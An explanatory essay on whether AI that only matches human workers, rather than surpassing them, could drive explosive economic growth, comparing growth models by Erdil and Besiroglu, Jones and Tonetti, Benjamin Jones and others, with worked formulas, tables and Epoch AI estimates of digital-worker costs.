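# Would AI that matches but does not exceed humans deliver explosive economic growth?

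## The question Erdil and Besiroglu left open

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the value of what an economy produces. In rich countries it has been slow and steady. Growth in the United States has stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years, even with the arrival of electrification, the car and the computer, according to the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. Some economists and AI researchers now ask whether artificial intelligence could break this pattern. Unlike a better tractor, a machine that can do whatever a worker does would add to the supply of workers.

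In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023, revised July 2024), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu set out the arguments on both sides and concluded that AI able to stand in for human labor across the economy could plausibly speed growth up about tenfold. They were then researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They have since founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, so they have a stake in the answer.

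Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive when real gross world product, the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year, is more than 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year. They use the earlier peak so that merely recovering from a disaster doesn't count. At 30 percent growth a year, the world economy doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with 23 years at 3 percent, and grows almost fourteenfold in a decade.

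### Why labor is the odd input out

Machines, buildings and computers are accumulable inputs, meaning that a firm can spend part of this year's output on having more of them next year. Firms can't increase the total number of human workers in this way. According to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a plain-language summary of the paper, labor is probably the only key input that an economy cannot readily scale up as it grows.

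For most of history, more food meant more surviving people, so output turned into labor, and more people also meant more inventions. Erdil and Besiroglu think this loop explains why growth sped up over the centuries, and why it stopped speeding up in the twentieth century, when richer societies no longer turned their extra output into larger populations. AI would restore the loop, because an economy could spend its extra output on chips to run more AI. A digital worker is the amount of AI that does the work of one human worker, and an economy could build digital workers the way it builds trucks.

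Total factor productivity is output per combined unit of labor and capital. A travel agency that arranges 5 percent more trips with the same staff and computers has raised its total factor productivity by 5 percent. Such gains come mainly from new ideas, which everyone can use at once without using them up.

Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments for explosive growth. The first is based on increasing returns. Doubling all the workers and machines roughly doubles output, but the additional researchers also raise total factor productivity, so output more than doubles, which leaves still more to reinvest. The second doesn't require new ideas, because cheap enough digital workers would let the workforce itself grow at explosive rates. The third is that even if people kept some tasks forever, automating the rest within a decade or two would produce a one-time gain in output so large that growth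 would be explosive while output was rising.

Against these they weigh nine counterarguments:

- regulation
- shortages of land, energy or other inputs that investment cannot expand
- slow automation
- AI that does not reliably do what its users want
- research that gets too hard
- faulty statistics
- a taste for human-made goods and services
- the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth
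- the limits of physics

Erdil and Besiroglu judge five of the nine "unlikely" to block explosive growth, which on their scale means a 10 to 33 percent chance, and the other four "very unlikely", which means 1 to 10 percent. They conclude that, given AI that can do most or all tasks, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which means a 33 to 66 percent chance.

Besiroglu on his own has given a higher estimate, about three-fourths, in the September 2024 Hear This Idea podcast episode *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*. In *The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate with Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy put the chance of growth at ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade at 10 to 20 percent.

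### The sixth open question

The sixth open question at the end of Erdil and Besiroglu's paper is "What is the economic value of superhuman intelligence?" There they raise the possibility that AI might turn out only as good as people, which is not among their nine counterarguments. Superhuman AI does a task better than any human could, while human-level AI does it only as well as a typical worker. Erdil and Besiroglu make the question quantitative by asking how much more valuable a person would be with a brain ten times larger or faster, and how much more energy and other overhead that brain would require.

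Erdil and Besiroglu offer a rough intuition, which they admit may be naive, that a brain twice as large is about four times as valuable. They give no evidence for the factor of four, but it matters a good deal. If a doubled brain costs twice as much to run and is worth four ordinary brains, spending on better workers yields twice as much as spending on more workers. If it is worth only two ordinary brains, both kinds of spending yield the same, and superhuman intelligence has no advantage over additional workers. Erdil and Besiroglu say that if superhuman intelligence proves extremely powerful, they would raise their estimate of the chances of explosive growth, which might then not need a large expansion of the world's computing hardware.

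Erdil and Besiroglu express the same uncertainty in their abstract, and again when they explain why their arguments tend to succeed or fail together. Very capable AI would help people find substitutes for scarce materials, automate the last remaining tasks and make a ban more expensive to maintain. Less capable AI would do less of all three. So the value of superhuman intelligence is an unknown that strengthens or weakens several of the nine objections, more than it is a tenth objection.

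On Hear This Idea, Besiroglu gave one reason for leaving such an important question open. Economists' standard models of production start from a fixed list of tasks and have no place for a task that no human could ever do, such as reading a book in ten seconds.

Besiroglu said explicitly on the podcast that the increasing-returns argument requires no superhuman speed, intelligence or coordination, so the open question is not a doubt about human-level AI. Any substitute for human labor would do if money could buy more of it; he mentioned artificial wombs and a hypothetical machine for duplicating people. In a 2025 interview with Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, he added that AI better than humans at everything might not accelerate growth at all if it were very expensive or very slow. Quality still matters in their view. When Patel asked whether a million copies of the mathematician John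 von Neumann would raise growth more than a million ordinary people, Erdil agreed that the effect would be much greater.

The paper comes close to the worry in one passage. Doubling the population can double output without making anybody richer. But if the newcomers are AI systems, whose consumption does not count, all the extra output has to go to the people already here, who may want better things rather than ten times as much of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu concede "some kernel of truth" in this, and they expect it to make explosive growth significantly harder if AI fails to speed up research. But they argue that people are far from running out of things to want, because in most countries, raising everybody to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output by orders of magnitude, with no new technology.

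### As good as a person, at the same price

A skeptic could object that a machine that does a job as well as a person, at the same price, leaves output unchanged.

A travel agency might replace an agent paid $60,000 a year with an AI system that costs the same and arranges the same trips. The agent's new work adds something to the economy, but the chips, electricity and engineers behind the system could have added about as much elsewhere, so the gain and loss roughly cancel. The agency also has no surplus to buy a second system, because the first earns only what it costs. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, instead attribute the main benefit of automation to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve rapidly.

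The objection is right if both quality and price are held fixed, but Erdil and Besiroglu's argument requires only quality to be fixed. "Matching humans" can mean at least five different things, and the travel agency example can illustrate all of them.

**Quality** is how good the result is. When planning a trip, a human-level system picks the itinerary a competent travel agent would have picked, while a superhuman one finds a route or fare that no agent would have found. There is a limit to how much a better itinerary can be worth to the traveler, but in drug design the limit is presumably much higher.

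**Cost** is the money needed to produce the same itinerary. A wage is paid every year and hardware is bought once, so the two can't be compared directly. The cost per digital worker is the price of the hardware that supplies one digital worker for as long as the hardware lasts. If the agency's system costs $60,000 and runs for four years, it costs $15,000 a year before electricity, a quarter of the agent's pay. A machine that does the job no better than a person can therefore still leave a large surplus to reinvest.

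**Speed** is how soon the answer comes. Getting an itinerary in four seconds instead of forty minutes greatly helps a traveler whose connection has just been canceled, but it hardly helps a couple planning a trip for next June. A faster system also handles more bookings in a day, so part of the benefit of speed is a lower cost per booking.

**Number of copies** is how many such workers can run at once. If an airline collapsed, the agency could start a thousand copies that morning and shut them down the following week, which it could not do with human staff. Besiroglu counts this among AI's advantages, along with working around the clock. But a thousand copies cannot speed up a chain of decisions in which each step depends on the one before. *The future of AI*, Epoch AI's forecasts page, lists a July 2026 report on the same problem in research, where limits on running work in parallel could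 delay runaway technological progress even after AI has automated research and development.

Copies also share their weaknesses. If one copy cannot make sense of visa rules, none of them can, whereas in an office of ten people somebody usually can. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), a theoretical paper on how firms combine people and machines, includes this effect in its model and finds that a team of people can outcompete a more competent AI. Copies need hardware too, and Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world when they wrote could run at most about 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the American labor force.

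**Range of tasks** is how much of the job the system can do at all. Erdil told Patel that booking flights and hotels, which people imagine is all a travel agent does, is not most of the job. Somebody also has to talk a hotel out of a cancellation fee and notice that the client's passport expires in May. Progress across tasks can be very uneven. The economics blog Noahpinion gives the example that few people expected AI to take on mathematicians' work before truck drivers', yet an AI model has disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for 87 years.

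Range matters because of bottlenecks, which are tasks or inputs that limit total output however abundant the others become. In his debate with Besiroglu, Clancy compared a bottleneck to the slowest worker on an assembly line, who sets the pace for everyone if the others cannot help. Transistors are a real example. According to *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, people today have 100 million times as many transistors on their desktops as in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times as productive.

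How much a bottleneck limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. Formally, it is the percentage by which the use of one input rises relative to another when its relative price falls by 1 percent. When the elasticity is below one, the scarce input holds back total output. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 between capital and labor in the United States.

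Suppose the agent splits her hours equally between booking and everything else, the two matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is one half. If AI then does unlimited booking for free, the agency's output doubles if her hours on the other work stay the same, and quadruples if she moves her booking hours there too. Superhuman booking cannot raise output any further, but AI that only matched her at the rest of her job could, provided it was cheap enough.

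## Models in which enough human-level workers are sufficient

AI that only matches people could still change growth if each digital worker earned enough to help pay for the next one. Robin Hanson made this argument in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), concluding that machines able to substitute for people could easily raise the steady growth rate tenfold or more. In the 2001 version, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, expensive machines at first do only the few jobs where they have the strongest advantage, and later they do most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu report that output in this model grows 4.3 percent a year before machine intelligence and about 40 percent after it, roughly the pace at which computing capacity was improving. They also credit Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *The Duplicator* with a similar argument. The essay considers the instant cloning of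 people, so the copies are no better than the originals.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, took models that economists had built to explain the past century's steady growth and changed one assumption, letting capital substitute very well for labor. Most of the models then produced explosive growth. Davidson still called the outcome "plausible but far from certain", partly because a few tasks that resist automation could hold back the rest.

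### When a bigger economy grows faster

Whether growth keeps speeding up depends on two numbers. The return to research is the long-run percentage gain in total factor productivity from 1 percent more research input. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), put it at about 0.32 for the United States, so each 1 percent of productivity takes about 3 percent more research. The return to scale is the percentage gain in output from 1 percent more of every accumulable input, with technology held fixed. Erdil and Besiroglu show that if an economy invests constant shares of its output in research and in those inputs, growth accelerates whenever

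return to research + return to scale > 1.

Today, capital is the only accumulable input. By the paper's figures, 1 percent more capital raises output by about 0.3 percent, so the sum is about 0.62, below the 1 needed for growth to accelerate. Once digital workers can replace human workers, doubling every accumulable input doubles output, so the return to scale is 1 and the sum rises to 1.32. Shortages of land or energy could lower the return to scale, but growth would still accelerate as long as that return stayed above 0.68.

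The condition determines whether growth speeds up, but not how soon it reaches 30 percent, and Erdil and Besiroglu accept that the acceleration might be short and stop before that point. Taken literally, the equations imply that output becomes infinite at a finite date, so something outside the model would have to limit growth.

Digital workers only have to match people, but they must do so in production as well as research. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of such models, Trammell and Korinek consider AI that automates research while every other job still needs people. If the return to research is one third, the extra output funds too little further research to keep growth going. With the population growing 1 percent a year, long-run productivity growth rises only from a third of a percent to half a percent, though a burst of rapid growth could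 come first as large amounts of computing hardware go into research. If machines can also replace people in production, output grows exponentially even without new technology, because machines build more machines.

The return to research could be higher for AI than for people, because a laboratory could copy its best system, while the average ability of human researchers has fallen as the profession has grown. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of the return, about 0.6, that removes the effect of this fall in ability. That is still too low for research alone to sustain growth, but they find returns above 1 in software and about 5 in semiconductors, assuming that discoveries made elsewhere contributed nothing to progress in those industries.

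They also add natural resources in fixed supply. If these account for 5 percent of income, a fully automated economy with steady technical progress grows 20 times as fast as total factor productivity, compared with about one and a half times today. With productivity rising 1 percent a year, the economy would grow 20 percent a year, which is enormous but not explosive. Automating research as well would raise growth further.

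### Growth from copying alone

Erdil and Besiroglu also work through a case in which technology stands still and the economy only adds more workers and machines. They start from the American economy of 2019, with about 180 million workers, $70 trillion of capital and $20 trillion of output. In the long run the fastest growth comes from putting 70 percent of investment into digital workers and 30 percent into other capital. Before depreciation, the growth rate is then

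growth = 1262 × saving rate × (cost per digital worker)^−0.7.

At a cost of $15,000 per digital worker, each dollar invested in this mix yields about $1.50 of output a year. An economy that saves 20 percent of its output reinvests 30 cents for every dollar invested, so it grows 30 percent a year. The $15,000 figure is Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for software as efficient as the human brain, running on 2023 chips. They assume the brain performs a million billion operations a second. If the estimate for the brain is ten times higher, each worker costs $150,000.

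Hardware also wears out and goes out of date. Allowing for this means subtracting 0.7 times the yearly depreciation rate of AI hardware and 0.3 times that of other capital. In a footnote, Erdil and Besiroglu consider a rate of 30 percent for both, which is harsh because buildings and most machines last far longer than AI chips. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma 2025), a simulation study for the research organization RAND, uses 15 percent for computing hardware and 5 percent for other capital. The table applies both sets of rates to the formula, assuming a saving rate of 20 percent. Results are rounded.

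| Cost per digital worker | Growth before depreciation | Depreciation of 15% on AI hardware, 5% on other capital | Depreciation of 30% on everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | 6% | −6% | −24% |
| $15,000 | 30% | 18% | 0% |
| $5,600 | 60% | 48% | 30% |
| $1,500 | 150% | 140% | 120% |

The top row shows a machine that matches people in both quality and cost. Its price of $150,000, spread over a three-year hardware life, comes to $50,000 a year, roughly an American wage. Such AI falls well short of delivering explosive growth even before depreciation is subtracted. The negative figures mean that a digital workforce at that price couldn't pay for its own replacement, not that the economy would shrink. Firms would therefore go on hiring people.

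In the harsh case, the $15,000 worker also produces no growth. Returning to 30 percent growth requires either about 2.7 times as much work per dollar or a saving rate of 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached.

Trammell and Korinek point out that AI with a fixed price and fixed abilities eventually becomes cheaper than a human worker, because ordinary progress raises wages. This could take a long time, since wages that rise 2 percent a year take 35 years to double.

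The $15,000 also leaves out robots. Erdil and Besiroglu put the price of an industrial welding robot at about $100,000. If every digital worker needed one, the formula would give growth before depreciation of about 7 percent instead of 30. Many jobs need no robot, and mass production should make robots cheaper, but physical work could cost more to automate than the thinking it requires.

Delays in building things matter less. In the paper's equations for gradual investment, an average lag of one year cuts growth from 30 percent to about 24 percent.

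### Better work and cheaper work

The formula has no separate term for quality. A $30,000 system that does the work of two people has the same effect on growth as a $15,000 system that does the work of one, because both cost $15,000 per digital worker.

This makes it possible to quantify Erdil and Besiroglu's intuition that a brain twice as large is four times as valuable. By that rule, a brain ten times as large is worth 100 ordinary brains. If it costs ten times as much, the cost per digital worker falls to a tenth, and growth before depreciation rises fivefold, from 30 percent to 150 percent. These figures come from applying the paper's formula, and Erdil and Besiroglu do not forecast them. A tenfold fall in the price of hardware, with no gain in intelligence, would raise growth by the same amount.

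The equivalence between an AI system and a number of human workers holds only for work that enough ordinary people could do. If no number of average chemists would find a certain drug, a system that finds it cannot sensibly be counted as some number of average chemists.

Sytsma builds a fuller model, in which AI also does research. Its AI agents can replicate, and each is between 1 and 10 times as productive as a person. Across 1,000 simulations of the years 2025 to 2045, growth averages 5.8 percent a year, with a median of 4.6 percent, compared with 1.8 percent without AI. These figures are modest partly because Sytsma assumes the economy invests between 0.3 and 10 percent of output in computing hardware, whereas in Erdil and Besiroglu's example, 14 percent of output goes into digital workers.

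The number of agents that a unit of computing power can run affects Sytsma's results more than anything else. But Sytsma varied this number a thousandfold and the agents' productivity in ordinary work only tenfold, so the result isn't evidence that quantity matters more than quality. The equation for output multiplies these two variables together.

Growth also depends heavily on the agents' share of the research workforce. Compared with a world in which AI is only a tool, annual growth is barely higher if that share is below a quarter, but over 15 percentage points higher by 2045 if it is above 90 percent.

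### When people keep a tenth of the tasks

Growth can also be explosive for a while even if AI never takes over every task. Suppose output depends equally on a large number of tasks, the elasticity of substitution between them is one half, and people permanently keep 10 percent of them. AI does the rest no better than people did, and workers can move to the tasks people keep. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate the gain in output when AI labor is unlimited, and the same model gives the gain for smaller amounts.

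| AI labor, as a multiple of the human workforce | Output, as a multiple of its earlier level | Years of 30% growth needed to get there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.6 |
| 9 | 10 | 8.8 |
| 90 | about 53 | 15 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 17.6 |

With nine times as much AI labor as human labor, total labor is ten times what it was with people alone. People do the tenth of the tasks reserved for them, AI does the rest, and every task gets ten times as much work as before. Up to this point, reserving a tenth of the tasks for people does not reduce output.

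With 90 times as much, each automated task gets 100 times its former labor, but the human tasks still get only ten times theirs. At an elasticity of one half, output is the harmonic mean of the amounts of work the tasks receive, which the smallest amounts pull down sharply. Output therefore rises to about 53 times its former level, and even unlimited AI labor would less than double it from there.

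A gain this large counts as explosive only if it arrives fast enough. A tenfold rise has to happen in under nine years to average 30 percent growth a year. The gain also shrinks sharply under less favorable assumptions. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity is one third, unlimited AI multiplies output by only eight.

Timing also matters because the last tasks to be automated add the most to output. If AI labor were unlimited and took over another 1 percent of all tasks each year, output would rise by about 2 percent in the first year and about 21 percent in the ninetieth. Slow automation could therefore keep growth below 30 percent until only the tenth of tasks reserved for people remained. Erdil and Besiroglu regard this argument for explosive growth as weaker than their others, since nobody has good evidence on what share of tasks would stay with people.

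### More of the same goods

These calculations treat output as a single quantity, so they don't address the objection that extra workers would only make more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that most people still live far below the standard of the richest people in their own country. They add that natural resources limit catching up to that standard no more than they limit growth through a larger population.

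Their reply works for a limited time. If there is room for a hundredfold increase in the kinds of goods that exist today, growth of 30 percent a year would use it up in less than 18 years. That would still be explosive growth, but the economy would then need new things to make. This is why they concede that explosive growth is much harder to get if AI doesn't speed up research.

In Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), growth also comes from accumulating digital workers, while general productivity stays constant. Its developers warn that their estimates may be too conservative, because AI could also speed up research across the economy. If the objection is right, the estimates may instead be too high, because the model values a larger quantity of work without accounting for whether people want what it produces.

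AI that matches people at every task matches them at research too, so a very large number of human-level AI researchers could be enough to develop new and better goods. This depends on how well many researchers can work in parallel. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which technical progress has a maximum speed, perhaps because one experiment has to finish before the next can begin. They also raise the possibility that researchers will need information that only everyday economic activity generates. If either limit is tight, more copies of the AI could still increase production of existing goods but would do little to speed up the development of new ones.

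## Models in which machines must outperform people

Jones and Tonetti's model gives an exact form to the travel agency objection, that a machine as good as a person at the same price leaves output unchanged. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and a firm uses people or machines for each task, whichever is cheaper. As machines improve, their cost falls until it equals that of the workers, and the firm switches. At the moment of the switch, it gets the same output from inputs worth the same amount, so total factor productivity doesn't change (Proposition 3).

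The gain comes afterwards. Suppose the agency hands its bookings to software on the day the software's cost falls to $60,000 a year, the same as the agent's pay. If the cost then keeps falling by 3.6 percent a year while agents' pay stays put, the agency saves about $2,200 in the first year and more than $18,000 a year after a decade. For a whole economy, Jones and Tonetti write productivity growth as

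productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement).

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, in percent a year. People hardly improved because the comparison excludes their tools. A graduate today probably inverts a matrix by hand no better than one in 1950. In private business as a whole, and in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined, machines improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people.

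They also calculate what would have happened if no more tasks had been automated after 1950 but machines had still improved as fast as they did. At least 87 percent of productivity growth would have disappeared. The tasks already automated would have become so cheap that capital's share of income fell almost to zero, and further improvement in those tasks would then have been worth very little.

These estimates depend on a shaky measurement of how much of each industry was automated in each decade. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the tasks and judge them one by one. If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, the gap shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.1 instead of their 0.3, the gap falls to 2.2 points and the lost growth to 57 percent.

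"Machine improvement" here means more output per unit of capital. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, this can come from doing better work or from doing the same work more cheaply. So machines have to beat people on cost, but the model doesn't require superhuman AI.

### Why growth explodes slowly

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output pays for research, research improves machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. In one simulation, machines keep their historical lead over people. Growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other simulation, every industry behaves like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then approaches 10 percent in 2040 and incomes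 become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In a newer run of this second simulation, which Charles Jones presented in his May 2026 talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040.

In the version of the first simulation where people's share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year, but it rises so slowly that little of the increase appears in the twenty-first century. What happens to the last few tasks also makes no visible difference for about 75 years.

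Until then, the tasks that people still do hold output back, and Jones and Tonetti show how little superhuman ability elsewhere can do about it. Suppose AI became infinitely productive at all the thinking work that can be done on a computer, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output would rise by less than 20 percent. (The figure would be larger if the displaced workers moved to other tasks, which the calculation doesn't allow.)

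The zero-gain result applies only to total factor productivity, so it doesn't cover growth that comes from adding labor or capital. If machines could do every task at exactly the cost of a worker, doubling the number of machines would double output with productivity unchanged. Erdil and Besiroglu describe this kind of copying, and its speed depends on the cost per digital worker. In Jones and Tonetti's own model, too, output is proportional to capital once no task needs a person, and because the machines also keep improving, growth is explosive.

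The result also assumes that costs fall gradually. An AI system that costs a quarter of an agent's pay when it comes onto the market produces a gain as soon as the agency adopts it.

Critics of the model have focused on what AI will be able to do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) proposes adding a stock of digital labor that grows through its own investment. This could relieve the main drag on growth, which is the slow growth of human labor. But capital in the model can already replace people at any task it can do, so a separate stock of digital workers would change the forecast much only if they could do tasks that other machines can't.

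Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also locates the disagreement there. The blog's author expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, because robots that do general work as well as a typical person should arrive around 2030. The post interprets Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation as implying that such robots arrive in the 2040s or later. The 2030 date relies on a large extrapolation from AI's rapid progress on cognitive tests to physical work, while Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from data that end between 2017 and 2023. Neither forecast requires robots that are better than people.

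### Research on a fixed budget

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that people should talk about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task, how soon, and what else limits progress when intelligence is plentiful. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from the Jones of Jones and Tonetti) tries to answer this for research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). In his model, the answer depends on the share of research tasks that AI does, how good it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks hold back overall progress.

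For the last of these he mostly uses an elasticity of substitution of one half. This matches an estimate for the typical scientific field, though that study measured how researchers of differing ability combine in teams, and not how people combine with machines. In his main example, machines do half of all research tasks and account for a third of research spending. If people go on doing a fraction *p* of the tasks they do today, and machines become infinitely good at all the others, then

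speed-up in progress = 1 ÷ (⅔ × *p*)².

If *p* is 1, meaning AI takes over nothing new, the speed-up is 2.25. Even this is generous, because it requires microscopes, buildings and particle accelerators to also become infinitely productive. If AI can do only half of the tasks that don't use human labor, the limit is 1.44.

The table follows from the full version of the equation. Its last column gives the average productivity machines need, across all the tasks they do, to speed up progress tenfold.

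| Share of today's human research tasks that AI takes over | Largest possible speed-up | Machine productivity needed for a tenfold speed-up, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | Impossible |
| 25% | 4 | Impossible |
| 50% | 9 | Impossible |
| 60% | 14 | About 116 |
| 80% | 56 | About 11 |
| 90% | 225 | About 6 |
| 100% | No limit | About 4 |

AI cannot deliver a tenfold speed-up until it has taken over about half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If it takes over 80 percent, machines need to be only about ten times as productive as today's to reach that speed-up. Benjamin Jones concludes that being able to do a wide range of tasks matters more than genius at a few, and that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not transform the economy if most research tasks still needed people.

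Productivity and price are interchangeable in this model too, so matching researchers can be compared directly with surpassing them. If AI did everything human researchers do, only as well as they do but at no cost, and laboratory equipment stayed as it is, the same equation would give a ninefold speed-up. If machines instead became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, the speed-up would be 2.25-fold.

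If AI costs as much as the researchers it replaces, it does not speed up research. Benjamin Jones considers a case in which machines take over every remaining task but do the work at the same cost as people. The laboratory's whole budget shifts to machines, and each dollar buys as much progress as before.

The fixed budget produces this result. In the model, progress at any moment is proportional to spending and wages are taken as given, so a laboratory with ten times the money could hire ten times as many scientists at the same pay and make ten times the progress. Benjamin Jones defends the wage assumption on the ground that research is only about 3 percent of the economy. But a country that tried to multiply its research tenfold would run short of scientists, and their pay would rise sharply. AI researchers that only broke even today would remove that shortage, because a growing economy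 could keep buying more of them. Jones deliberately leaves out the feedback loop between output and research that Erdil and Besiroglu's first argument depends on.

His speed-ups are also only initial, and he expects the longer-run effect on growth to be smaller because research gets harder as a field advances. A tenfold speed-up in some fields would raise economy-wide growth by much less than tenfold, since slower-advancing fields would hold back the rest.

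### When experiments need the same chips

Matching people may not be enough in AI research itself. *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, a January 2025 essay in Inference Magazine, notes that leading AI companies have more ideas than computing power to test them. An AI that does research runs on the same kind of chips as the experiments. If its ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers, each chip it uses is taken from an equally promising experiment, so the company should run "zero copies" of it.

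The essay quotes a Google DeepMind researcher's guess that ten times the computing power would make work on the company's Gemini models about five times faster. If the same relation holds for small changes, giving a tenth of the experimental chips to AI researchers would slow progress by about 7 percent. The AI researchers' ideas would have to be good enough to make up for that slowdown.

Seven percent is a fairly low bar, and it falls as AI gets cheaper to run. An AI researcher that uses a thousandth of the computing power of the experiments it plans costs the company almost nothing. Inference Magazine accepts that low running costs would change its conclusion. It also says that a system with worse ideas than people's could still help by building the tests that show whether an experiment worked, or by giving human researchers more time to think. The argument is strongest where a laboratory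 already has more good ideas than it can afford to test, and applies less to a field with plenty of equipment and few experts.

### Returns that level off

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, base their model on the idea that intelligence needs physical resources to get anything done. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers everything that people can do remotely, and a physical sector. Intelligence helps people and machines use physical resources well, but once nothing is wasted, more intelligence doesn't increase output. AI could write better teaching materials, for example, but a teacher would still have to get a class of seven-year-olds to use them. In the model, returns to intelligence level off whenever the elasticity of substitution between the two sectors is below one, but if it is above one, output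 can keep rising as AI grows.

Kording and Marinescu cite evidence that cognitive ability declines slightly as pay rises among the top 3 percent of Swedish earners. They also point out that two future Nobel laureates scored too low on IQ tests to be included in a famous study of gifted children. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak, while computing power was doubling every couple of years.

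The evidence on individuals is weak for this purpose because it covers only differences within the human range, and because a person's earnings are a poor measure of what their discoveries are worth to everyone else. The record of computers is more informative, since they have long been superhuman at arithmetic, but it shows the limits of being superhuman at a few tasks rather than at every task.

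The larger difficulty is that Kording and Marinescu treat the physical sector as almost stationary next to AI, because American capital input grew only 3.4 percent a year from 1987 to 2024. During those years, people had to build and operate the machines. Robots as capable as a typical worker could build more robots, which would make the physical sector accumulable too. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that many people who argue from physical limits never estimate how much growth those limits would allow.

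Kording and Marinescu report that the average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and costs about $20,000 now, with the decline slowing. Adding a $20,000 robot to Erdil and Besiroglu's $15,000 digital worker gives growth of about 17 percent a year before depreciation, compared with 7 percent for their $100,000 robot. However, an ordinary industrial robot can't do most physical jobs, so a general-purpose one may well cost more.

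### Work that copies can't do

All of these models may undervalue superhuman AI because, like the digital-worker formula, they cannot account for work that no number of ordinary people could do. A person who had read and understood everything on the internet would see connections that no team of specialists could, because no member would know both parts of the idea. Such a mind might easily make many discoveries that had been impossible for everyone before it, and past evidence that research is getting harder would then be a poor guide to its first year of work. Benjamin Jones makes the related point that each researcher masters a smaller part of knowledge as it accumulates, and that AI might escape this limit. He notes that his model represents such creative search only in a simple way.

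Modelers can partly avoid the problem by converting ability into copies in small steps. Suppose that making every researcher slightly better speeds up progress by half, and that tripling their number would do the same. If each further step in ability also speeds up progress by half, a little under six steps make progress ten times faster, which the model counts as about 500 times as many researchers. This number is only a unit of account, so modelers don't have to believe that 500 times as many ordinary researchers could do the same work.

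The method requires returns to ability to continue beyond the human range at the same rate as within it. No one has data on that. Returns could fall, as Kording and Marinescu expect, or rise, because the first mind to surpass everyone could make many discoveries that no one else could.

Superhuman ability could also change which tasks are necessary. If AI could predict an experiment's result reliably enough, laboratories would no longer have to run it. Kording and Marinescu similarly say that technology might gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones, in which case returns to intelligence would not level off. Improving AI's quality would then widen the range of tasks it can do, which is the variable that matters most in both Joneses' models.

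### Where the models part ways

Economists disagree more about future growth than about the strength of bottlenecks. In Erdil and Besiroglu's example, where people keep a tenth of the tasks, the one-time gain is a hundredfold at an elasticity of one half. At Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, the gain is still about 27-fold, enough for more than twelve years of growth at 30 percent. The forecasts differ mainly because Jones and Tonetti expect machines to take over tasks gradually, over many decades, while Erdil and Besiroglu ask what happens once AI can do nearly all of them.

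The other main difference is whether the resources behind the AI can grow. Proposition 3 holds inputs constant, Benjamin Jones holds the research budget constant, and Inference Magazine holds the supply of chips constant. Each assumption removes the benefit of having more workers, so AI must be cheaper or better than people to add anything. If output can buy more AI, AI can do every task, and each digital worker costs little, human-level quality is enough for explosive growth. Among the arguments that matching people is not enough, only the one about scarce chips requires AI to have better ideas than the best people. In the others, AI could be no better than people if it were much cheaper.

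## Measurements of current AI and forecasts of growth

The cost of AI labor today depends on how much work a chip can do. In October 2025, Epoch AI roughly estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware to run about 7 million digital workers, counting only tasks that its models could already do.

Epoch AI compares people and machines by the number of tokens they process. Tokens are the words and word fragments that language models read and write. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips for running its models. From that figure and ChatGPT's message counts, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day.

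It then converted tokens into workers in two ways. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's output would equal that of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour, which gives 2.4 million to 24 million workers. The figure of 7 million combines the two methods, and its 90 percent interval runs from 400,000 to about 300 million.

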